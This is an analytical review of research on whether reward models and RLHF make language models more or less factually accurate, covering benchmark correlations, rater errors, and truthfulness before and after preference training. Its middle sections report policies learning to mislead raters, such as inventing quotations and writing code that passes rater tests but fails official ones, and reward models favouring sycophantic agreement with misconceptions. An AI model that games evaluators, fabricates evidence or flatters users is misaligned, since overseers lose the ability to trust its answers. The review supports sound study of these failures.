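Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, which cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), code (HumanEval+), reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), following instructions (IFEval), chat (AlpacaEval 2) and short factual questions (PopQA). Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the one it scored highest counted as the response. The correlation between the reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on the seven tests was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

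The Factuality subset best predicted the seven-test average. But only one of the seven tests, PopQA, is about factual recall, and it had one of the weaker links to the benchmark. The Math subset, by contrast, predicted the mathematics and code results especially well. Factuality may therefore predict the average because it reflects a general ability to judge answers.

Malik and colleagues point out that PopQA also correlates weakly with the other six tests. PopQA may differ from those tests in the same way that Knowledge differed from Mathematics in JudgeBench, since a reward model that hasn't learned a fact has little other basis for judging answers about it.

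The 0.87 also depends on the model that wrote the answers. The team tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but more of their 16 answers were correct, so the reward models had fewer wrong answers to reject. With those models, results on the different tests did not correlate with one another. The team chose Tulu 3 8B SFT because the quality of its answers varied more.

### Seventeen policies trained with PPO

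In the reinforcement-learning experiment, Malik and colleagues trained the same starting model with PPO against 17 reward models, using prompts from the Tulu mix. They scored each trained model by its average over nine tests and reported the best checkpoint from its training. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu mix scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N average | PPO average |
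|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 8B, trained on the Tulu mix or both mixes | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu 8B, trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 8B, trained on the Skywork mix only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score made no visible difference to how well the trained policy did. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6.

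The benchmark score does matter among the three reversed-label reward models. The systematically wrong one made the policy much worse, and the near-chance one barely changed it. The third scored 42.0 and produced a policy that scored 56.4, less than halfway from the starting score to the plateau around 60. A very bad reward model does harm, and the benchmark score stops predicting the result somewhere between 42 and 50. One run at 42.0 and one at 49.8 are too few to locate that point precisely.

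Because the team published all 17 results, we can calculate the correlations for different groups of reward models.

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The 14 trained on unreversed labels | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| The nine in the first row above | 0.72 | −0.25 |

The positive correlation with PPO results depends entirely on three reward models that no developer would use. Without them, the correlation is equally strong but negative. Among the other 14, the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the worst policy. The −0.25 correlation for the nine models is probably not meaningful, since their policies differ by about one point.

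The nine reward models may not be equally good, despite the plateau. DPO on the Tulu mix ended at about the same level, so the limit may come from the starting model, the data or the tests. The table also reports only the best checkpoint, so it would not show whether a policy got worse with further training against its reward model.

### Why the highest scorers trained the worst policies

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the best RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The same three reward models also scored highest of the 17 on both RM-Bench and the original RewardBench, so using either of those benchmarks to choose a reward model wouldn't have helped.

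Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to lineage. Both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy come from Llama 3.1 8B Base, but different teams gave them different later training, so the mismatch is narrower than one between unrelated model families. The preference data can't explain the poor results, because these three reward models trained on the same mixes as the nine successful ones. Data does seem to matter separately, since two reward models of the right lineage, trained only on the Skywork mix, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5. The team suggests that the reward models' training prompts were too different from those used in PPO.

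It's less clear why lineage should matter. In best-of-N, the Llama-based reward models ranked answers from the same Tulu model better than any other reward models did, so the problem probably starts when training moves the policy away from its original answers.

One possible cause is that reward models favour answers from their own base models. When the team compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, each kind of reward model ranked its own base model's answers slightly higher than other kinds did. A small preference for Llama's way of writing might not affect a choice among 16 Tulu answers, but PPO could amplify it over many updates.

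Another possible cause is the scale of the scores. If the Llama-based models' scores are more spread out, the same KL penalty would restrain the policy less. The team repeated these runs with $\beta = 0.0325$ instead of 0.05, and the poor results persisted. But lowering $\beta$ weakens the penalty further, so this doesn't rule out the explanation, and raising $\beta$ would be a better test.

They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and train a new one from their own language model, rather than download the finished one.

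### How much of the average is about facts

Malik and colleagues don't list the nine tests behind the PPO averages, but describe them as the Tulu 3 evaluation suite without HumanEval and DROP. Going by the suite's main tests, the nine should be the seven from the best-of-N experiment plus MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. If so, three of the nine test facts.

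An average like this can't show whether RLHF makes a policy less truthful. If a policy's TruthfulQA score fell by 10 points, the average would fall by 1.1, about the whole spread among the nine policies on the plateau. The average's rise from 54 to 60 is a total gain of about 54 points across the nine tests, and all of it could have come from mathematics, instruction following and chat. Some of these policies may have become more truthful and others less so.

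The Factuality subset doesn't predict the PPO average any better than the full benchmark does. Among the nine reward models, the lowest Factuality score was 57.3% (if we correct for what look like shifted column headings in the appendix) and the highest was 76.4%, yet the PPO averages of the policies trained with those two models were within half a point of each other. It would be more relevant to compare Factuality scores with the policies' PopQA and TruthfulQA results, but the team published only the averages.

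### RM-Bench and four policies

Liu and colleagues checked RM-Bench against policies from the project that had trained reward models on HH-RLHF and three other data sets. The project had used each of the four reward models to train a policy with PPO, keeping the settings the same. Liu and colleagues compared each policy's improvement on tests of mathematics and reasoning, code, and safety with its reward model's accuracy in the matching part of RM-Bench. They used style-opposed accuracy for mathematics and safety, and matched-style accuracy for code.

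The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for the original RewardBench. The abstract calls this a strong correlation and the body of the paper calls it moderate, but even "moderate" may overstate it. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each of four reward models in each of the three areas. Because the same four models were used in every area, the points aren't independent, and the real uncertainty is larger than the p-values suggest. None of the tests measured factual recall.

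Their other check is closer to the presentation claim. They scored the four policies on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, with and without a correction for length and Markdown. The correction lowered scores less for policies whose reward models had higher style-opposed accuracy on RM-Bench Chat. This suggests that a reward model's style bias carries over to the policy, although four policies are a very small sample. It doesn't show that the more elaborate answers were less true.

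### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* and reported that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. Their policies, three small T5 language models, learned to write long answers to ambiguous questions using supplied passages. The reward models were classifiers saved at different stages of training, and their accuracy at judging factuality ranged from 64% to 77%. After PPO, a separate classifier judged how factual the policies' answers were, a measure the other experiments lacked.

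There are two reasons to doubt the result. The judging classifier was only 77.8% accurate, about the same as the best reward model in the experiment, so its mistakes could explain small differences between policies. Chen and colleagues also compared many reward models, most of them less accurate than the best one, so if chance differences between runs decided which policy came out best, its reward model would usually be a moderately accurate one.

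Their explanation is also inconsistent. They first say that the best factuality reward model gives higher and less variable rewards than the most accurate one, but later say that its rewards are higher and more varied. They present the main results as three-dimensional plots and give no number in the text for the best level of accuracy. These problems make the study weak evidence that a better fact-checker trains a less factual policy.

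There is better evidence for the more modest claim that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a reward model trains a policy. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models and measured the improvement after one pass over the prompts. Reward variance mattered more than accuracy in these experiments. It measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write.

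| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the policy's true improvement |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative signs are partly an artefact, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. One of the six reward models was the perfectly accurate one whose score gaps they had deliberately shrunk. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's own answers rose along with variance, so we can't tell from them which of the two properties helped. Accuracy still helps over a longer run, because less accurate reward models raised the true reward faster at first, but the improvement levelled off sooner and could reverse.

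They also trained several starting policies with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. No single reward model was best for all the policies. Training with the lowest scorer always raised its own reward the most, but this didn't produce a matching gain in "true" quality. "True" quality here means the score from another reward model, ArmoRM, so the experiments don't measure factual accuracy. Like the lineage result, this suggests testing a reward model on the particular policy it will train.

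### Larger comparisons in 2026

The closest thing to a replication is *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team. They trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and again used ArmoRM as the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They report similar results with accuracy measured on RewardBench 2, and with a GPT model judging the policies instead of ArmoRM.

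They also offer an explanation. In a simplified policy that treats each answer separately and has no KL penalty, let $V$ be the average reward of the policy's current answers. The quantity that sets the probability of answer $y$ (its logit, $z_y$) then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

Training makes an answer less likely if it scores below $V$, regardless of how it ranks against other answers. Suppose a true answer scores 0.2, a false one scores 0.3, and $V$ is 0.5. A benchmark would count this as a failure, but training would make both answers less likely. The error does much more harm if the false answer scores above $V$.

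Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose a policy writes a vague but acceptable answer 30% of the time, an exact answer 1% of the time and bad answers the rest of the time, with correct rewards of 0.8, 1 and −1. The average reward $V$ is then −0.44. The logit of the vague answer rises at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24, or 0.37, while that of the exact answer rises at 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014. The policy learns the vague answer first and can keep giving it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gave the vague answer a low score, the policy would learn the exact answer sooner.

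Shang and colleagues used this idea to define a version of accuracy that doesn't count wrong rankings when every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations with improvement were also below 0.4.

Two industry reports also found that benchmark scores can mislead. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher score on the original RewardBench didn't always lead to a better chat policy. Policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The length bias from RM-Bench therefore appeared in a trained policy, although the tests covered chat, mathematics and code rather than facts.

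*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two LLM judges with similar accuracy at judging pairs of answers on RewardBench 2. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B scored 88.5%, where guessing gets 50%. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the trained model's average score on general, science, code and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B.

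Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to judges reaching correct verdicts for bad reasons. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, the explanations for 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts didn't match the reference, against 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. A judge that picks the right answer because of its bullet points will also reward bullet points in a wrong answer. But with only two judges, many other differences could explain the result. For example, Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model series as the policy, and this shared lineage may have helped it, as it did in the Tulu experiments.

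## Human raters and convincing wrong answers

A reward model can score a false answer too high because it learned its labels badly or because it accurately learned labels that were wrong, as in the Canberra example. Experiments with real raters suggest that people usually prefer true answers, but less reliably when the false answer sounds confident or comes with a good argument. The evidence that RLHF teaches a policy to exploit this tendency is weaker, because the main experiment has a serious design problem.

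### Raters miss more errors in confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

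That could mean raters don't mind factual errors, or that they don't notice them. A second experiment suggests they often don't notice. The team instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, hid the instruction from the raters, and checked a sample of 300 answers for factual errors themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers did, and the shortfall was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers also found more errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

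Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may also sound more assured. They also concede that their checks weren't strictly unbiased.

Screening the raters doesn't remove the difficulty. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency* used only workers who had passed a test of three annotation tasks.

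Even so, the 2022 paper reports only modest agreement about whether a summary contained any factual error, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.19 for errors that distort information in the source text.

### A convincing falsehood against a correction

Preference labels come from raters choosing between answers, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested that choice in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions, of which about half came from either the TruthfulQA test or a podcast that debunks health fads, and the rest came from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment, and the choice is between an answer that convincingly agrees and one that corrects the user.

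The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored an answer agreeing with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true.

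The comparison favoured the false answers, because the team sampled 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, but describes no such selection for the corrections. A preference for longer answers probably also explains part of the 95%, since the bare corrections gave no details. But RLHF also selects for high-scoring answers, so a strongly optimised policy might produce false answers of similar quality.

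Five crowdworkers then compared each agreeing answer with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they weren't the users who held the misconceptions. A user who already believes the claim may be harder to convince.

Collecting more labels helps only if raters are right more than half the time. If five independent raters each pick the true answer 60% of the time, the majority picks it 68% of the time, but if they each pick it 40% of the time, the majority picks it only 32% of the time.

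Sharma and colleagues also looked for this pressure in existing data. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF for 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although none changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

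*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later re-examined HH-RLHF and two other data sets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid, and found a weaker effect. People's preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The labels can therefore still reward flattery on particular topics or for particular users, but not everywhere.

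### Training a policy to pass the raters

If raters sometimes accept convincing errors, a policy could raise its reward by making its errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 on average).

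They trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, one for each task. The reading policy had two versions, one trained against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and the other against a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so the team gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests.

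They based this rule on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

The raters then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

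| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness hardly changed. Wen and colleagues report that it fell by 1.8 points in the Chatbot Arena run. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that column can't come from better answers.

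The published figures also show where the extra approval went. Let $a$ be the share of all answers that are correct and accepted, $b$ the share that are wrong and accepted, and $c$ the share that are correct. Then

$$\text{approval} = a + b, \qquad \text{error rate} = (c - a) + b$$

In the Chatbot Arena run, approval rose by 9.4 points and the error rate by 7.4, while $c$ fell by 1.8. Solving the two equations gives a rise of 9.3 points in $b$ and 0.1 in $a$, so nearly all of the additional approval went to wrong answers.

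Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. In each run, the policy got only about 100 questions wrong both times, so the rises in the last column have a margin of error of roughly 13 points if each answer received one verdict. The rises are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

The trained reading policy invented more persuasive evidence. In one answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations containing economic statistics, and the rater said they agreed because of those statistics. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read. One of its programs passed all of the rater's own tests but only 26.8% of the official tests.

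As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not PPO itself, caused the problem. But the scoring counted "unsure" as a rejection, and the control policy for reading gave unconvincing explanations that led many raters to choose "unsure". Raters may have rejected some of its wrong answers because it argued badly, which is little evidence of honesty.

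### The reward model never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was correct. The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training, and GPT-4o judged that this was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could raise its reward mainly by making its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

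They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, and had the policy reason before answering. With a general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the language model or the prompts as well as on the missing text.

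*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports the first author's reply that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either, but objects that those judges had other aids. The reply has some merit, because a hurried labeller who never opens the source can't reward accuracy either. But that is an extreme case, in which the reward contains almost no information about truth. Sharma's raters, by contrast, usually favoured the correction.

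The critique reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study, so it doesn't show whether raters would accept more wrong answers from the corrected policy. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still give more persuasive wrong answers.

The programming result is better evidence that raters' habits can cause the problem, because the reward copied something the raters actually did. But it has milder versions of the same flaws. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The team also wrote the reward rule by hand instead of training a reward model on labels.

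In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and on the Marketplace benchmark it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The study measured misleading language, which isn't the same as false answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 steered people towards wrong answers more effectively than paid human persuaders. The models were told to mislead, so the result shows that people are vulnerable to such arguments, but not that RLHF teaches models to make them.

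### Experts, search engines and AI labellers

Developers can give raters better conditions than these experiments did. At 250 words a minute, a rater with three minutes could read about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers as a common error in preference data and recommends fact-checking, expert labels and retrieval of sources. The Skywork team's search-engine rule for annotators is one example.

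Older data sets had looser controls. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic chose the crowdworkers for its 2022 work mainly for the sophistication of their conversations. It banned a few who supplied very poor data but didn't otherwise filter workers by label quality.

The choice of raters can change the labels considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, and the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This figure can't be applied to factual questions, because these were value judgements with no answer key to show which group was right.

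A language model could also replace the raters. GPT-4o's labels worked well for RewardBench 2 Factuality, but its results on JudgeBench Knowledge suggest that it would mark many false answers as preferred on hard exam questions. Its mistakes may also be more systematic than those of a varied group of people.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that human annotators failed to notice when the researchers had swapped their choices, and that LLM judges relied on superficial cues. Reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard metrics.

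### A perfect fit to the wrong labels

If most raters choose a convincing false answer over the true one, a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores the false answer higher. With a weak KL penalty, the policy can then learn to give the false answer much more often than the true one, even if only a slim majority of raters preferred it. A larger reward model or more labels from the same raters would only reproduce their preference more precisely.

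If raters prefer convincing wrong answers, the held-out preference labels contain the same error as the training labels, so accuracy on them can't reveal it. Factual benchmarks avoid this problem because their labels don't come from the same raters. But a low benchmark score doesn't show whether the reward model failed to learn from good labels or accurately learned bad ones. Having the original raters judge the benchmark pairs under their usual conditions would help distinguish these explanations.

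## Factual accuracy measured before and after preference training

Several teams have tested the training claim directly by measuring a policy's factual accuracy before and after preference training. The results since 2022 range from a large gain in truthfulness to a modest loss. In two of the experiments, most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before preference training in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

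### Llama 2 at each stage of training

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 after each stage of training. It used FActScore, a program that splits an answer into short claims, checks each one against reference text and reports the percentage that are correct. In the main test, the model wrote biographies of 183 people.

Hallucination has two suspected causes. Example answers written by people can contain facts that the model never learned, so imitating them may teach it to state things it doesn't know. Rewards that favour long answers may also cause hallucination.

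They tested the first cause on the 7-billion-parameter version. The model wrote more accurate biographies when it was given retrieved documents, so those biographies seemed like good training material. The table shows the results of using them to train a model that had no access to the documents.

| Llama 2 7B | Claims correct | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
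| Pretrained | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved documents | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on document-assisted biographies | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, document-assisted biographies over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The last DPO run lowered accuracy by 12 points from its SFT starting point, even though the chosen biographies were more accurate on average than the rejected ones. The policy apparently learned to write as if it had looked things up. It made about 48 claims per biography, compared with about 35 in the chosen ones, so it wasn't just copying their length.

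Training on preference labels that favour true answers can still make a policy less truthful. This failure probably matters less for PPO, which scores answers the policy wrote itself. The DPO run on the model's own biographies is closer to PPO in this respect, and it raised accuracy by about four points.

### How much of the loss came from preferences

For the main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter version in the standard way, with SFT followed by DPO. SFT used 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. For DPO, the SFT model wrote several answers to each prompt and rated them itself, and the ratings determined the preference pairs. The experiment didn't use a reward model trained on human choices, so the results show the effect of an LLM judge that favors detailed answers.

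Besides biographies, they tested 241 factual prompts from AlpacaEval (Alpaca Fact) and 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from a collection called FAVA.

| Llama 2 70B | Biographies | Correct / false claims per biography | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, shown five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 / 13.5 | | |
| Standard SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Standard SFT, standard DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% | 52.9% |
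| FLAME SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 / 19.5 | 41.4% | 54.2% |
| FLAME SFT, standard DPO | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| FLAME SFT, FLAME DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained by Meta | 33.2% | 23.4 / 43.6 | 39.3% | 47.5% |

On biographies, standard SFT lowered accuracy by 8.4 points and standard DPO by another 2.4. On Alpaca Fact, the same DPO training raised accuracy by 3.0 points. The policy made more false claims per answer on all three tests, but also more correct ones, because its answers became 22% longer on biographies and more than 60% longer on the other two.

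The results differ between tests because the share of added claims that were correct differs. After DPO, each biography contained 11.7 more claims, but the number of correct claims rose by only 3.5, or 30% of the increase. The share was 53% on Alpaca Fact and 87% on FAVA. A reward for length therefore lowers accuracy most when the model has no more correct facts to add, which happens quickly with an obscure person.

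FLAME, the team's alternative, changes both SFT and DPO. The model first sorts instructions by whether they need a factual answer. For those that do, SFT uses answers that the pretrained model wrote itself, so they contain little that is new to it. DPO then uses additional pairs in which the preferred answer has the highest share of correct claims and the rejected answer has the lowest, as measured by a fact-checking program. The team dropped pairs whose answers differed much in general quality.

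FLAME raised biography accuracy by 5.6 points over standard training without making the answers less helpful, and a GPT-4 judge preferred its answers 51.2% of the time. The new SFT data contributed 3 to 4 points and the factual pairs about 2, depending on which change is counted first. When Lin and colleagues asked for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the FLAME model wrote a relatively short answer, while the standard model wrote a detailed one with many false facts.

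FLAME still scored below the pretrained model's 53.1%. But the pretrained model made only about 29 claims per biography, compared with 54 for FLAME, and it is easier to be accurate when making fewer claims.

### InstructGPT improved on one test and not on another

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured the truthfulness of InstructGPT in two ways. One was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The other was how often a model made up information in "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising, where the prompt contains everything the model needs.

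The table gives the TruthfulQA results for the 175-billion-parameter models. For the last two columns, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain. One of the PPO models kept training on ordinary web text during RLHF to preserve its other abilities. OpenAI called this version InstructGPT.

| Model | True | True and informative | True, told to decline if unsure | True and informative, told to decline if unsure |
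|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| PPO with web text | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, SFT made the answers more truthful mainly by making them less informative. PPO then raised the share of true and informative answers from 27% to 75%. This is the largest gain in any of these experiments, but its size is uncertain because trained classifiers judged the answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement over GPT-3 in human evaluations as small but significant.

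On closed-domain tasks, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. But the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models did so less often than the PPO models. Preference training seems to have made the model better at rejecting misconceptions but worse at keeping to the text it was given.

The instructions to labellers may be part of the reason. Labellers prioritized helpfulness when they ranked answers for training, and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. An invented detail can make a summary look more helpful.

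The comparison with SFT is also confounded by differences in earlier training. The SFT models in the results had made 16 passes over the example answers, while PPO started from a different model that had made two passes with some web text mixed in. This could explain some of the difference between the SFT and PPO results.

### The same test with the opposite result

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) also used TruthfulQA in *More RLHF, More Trust?* and found that RLHF lowered truthfulness. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. They first ran SFT on the chosen answers, then ran PPO and DPO separately, each starting from the SFT model.

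Accuracy fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. This appears to be a relative fall, so a score of 40% would become 30%. SFT caused most of the fall, as in the biography results. The reward model, which agreed with 69% of held-out human choices, can account for at most the rest.

On TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues had their model write answers, and it could get credit for truthfulness by declining to commit itself. Li and colleagues had theirs pick the right answer from four or five options, so it could not decline and answer length did not matter. The SFT data Li and colleagues used may also have hurt truthfulness, since a language model wrote the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, while OpenAI's contractors wrote example answers by hand.

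Model size is a less convincing explanation, because PPO also raised the truthfulness of Ouyang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, from 32% after SFT to 55%. When they mixed web text into the PPO training, though, it scored 30%, slightly below GPT-3 of the same size.

FLAME's results on TruthfulQA are even harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues scored answers by their word overlap with reference answers, using two standard formulas that don't measure whether a statement is true. Standard DPO lowered one score from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the other from 0.20 to 0.54. Lin and colleagues suggest that answer length causes the disagreement.

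TruthfulQA and biography tests measure different abilities. A model usually has the information it needs to reject a popular myth, because the debunking is also on the web, and preference training can teach it to use that information. Preference training can't easily teach it facts it lacks, such as the birthplace of a minor actress. A model could therefore become more truthful on TruthfulQA and less truthful in biographies during the same training run.

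### Confidence can change when accuracy doesn't

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it assigns a 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. Preference training can make a model less calibrated without changing which answer it assigns the highest probability.

Suppose that on some group of questions the policy writes its favourite answer 60% of the time, and that this answer is right for 60% of the questions. Now suppose the reward model scores the favourite 0.1 above the alternative every time. By the odds formula, with $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of the favourite rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4:

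$$\frac{0.6 \times 7.4}{0.6 \times 7.4 + 0.4} \approx 92\%$$

The policy now gives the answer 92% of the time, but that answer is still right for only 60% of the questions. A test that scores the model's most likely answer would show no change in accuracy. A reward model that shares the policy's mistakes could easily cause this.

The "I have no comment" results give a rough check on whether a trained policy can still separate questions it would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. With that instruction, the PPO model's share of true but uninformative answers rose from almost zero to about 36%. False answers fell by 19 points and correct, informative ones by 16. If the model had declined at random, it would have lost about three correct answers for each false one, since it was right three times as often as it was wrong. It lost slightly less than one, so it declined disproportionately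 often on questions it was likely to get wrong.

The same instruction increased false answers from 29% to 39% in the version with web text. Two PPO models with similar training therefore responded in opposite ways, and neither result is enough to conclude that RLHF preserves or destroys a model's ability to recognize its own uncertainty.

### Preference training alone, in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments hold the starting model fixed and change only the preference training. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) ran standard DPO on seven open models, using data built from the Skywork preference collection. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer's factual reliability from 0 to 10, and the team counted answers rated below 5 as hallucinations.

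| Model | Hallucination rate before DPO | After DPO | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | −12.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | +5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | +3.2 |
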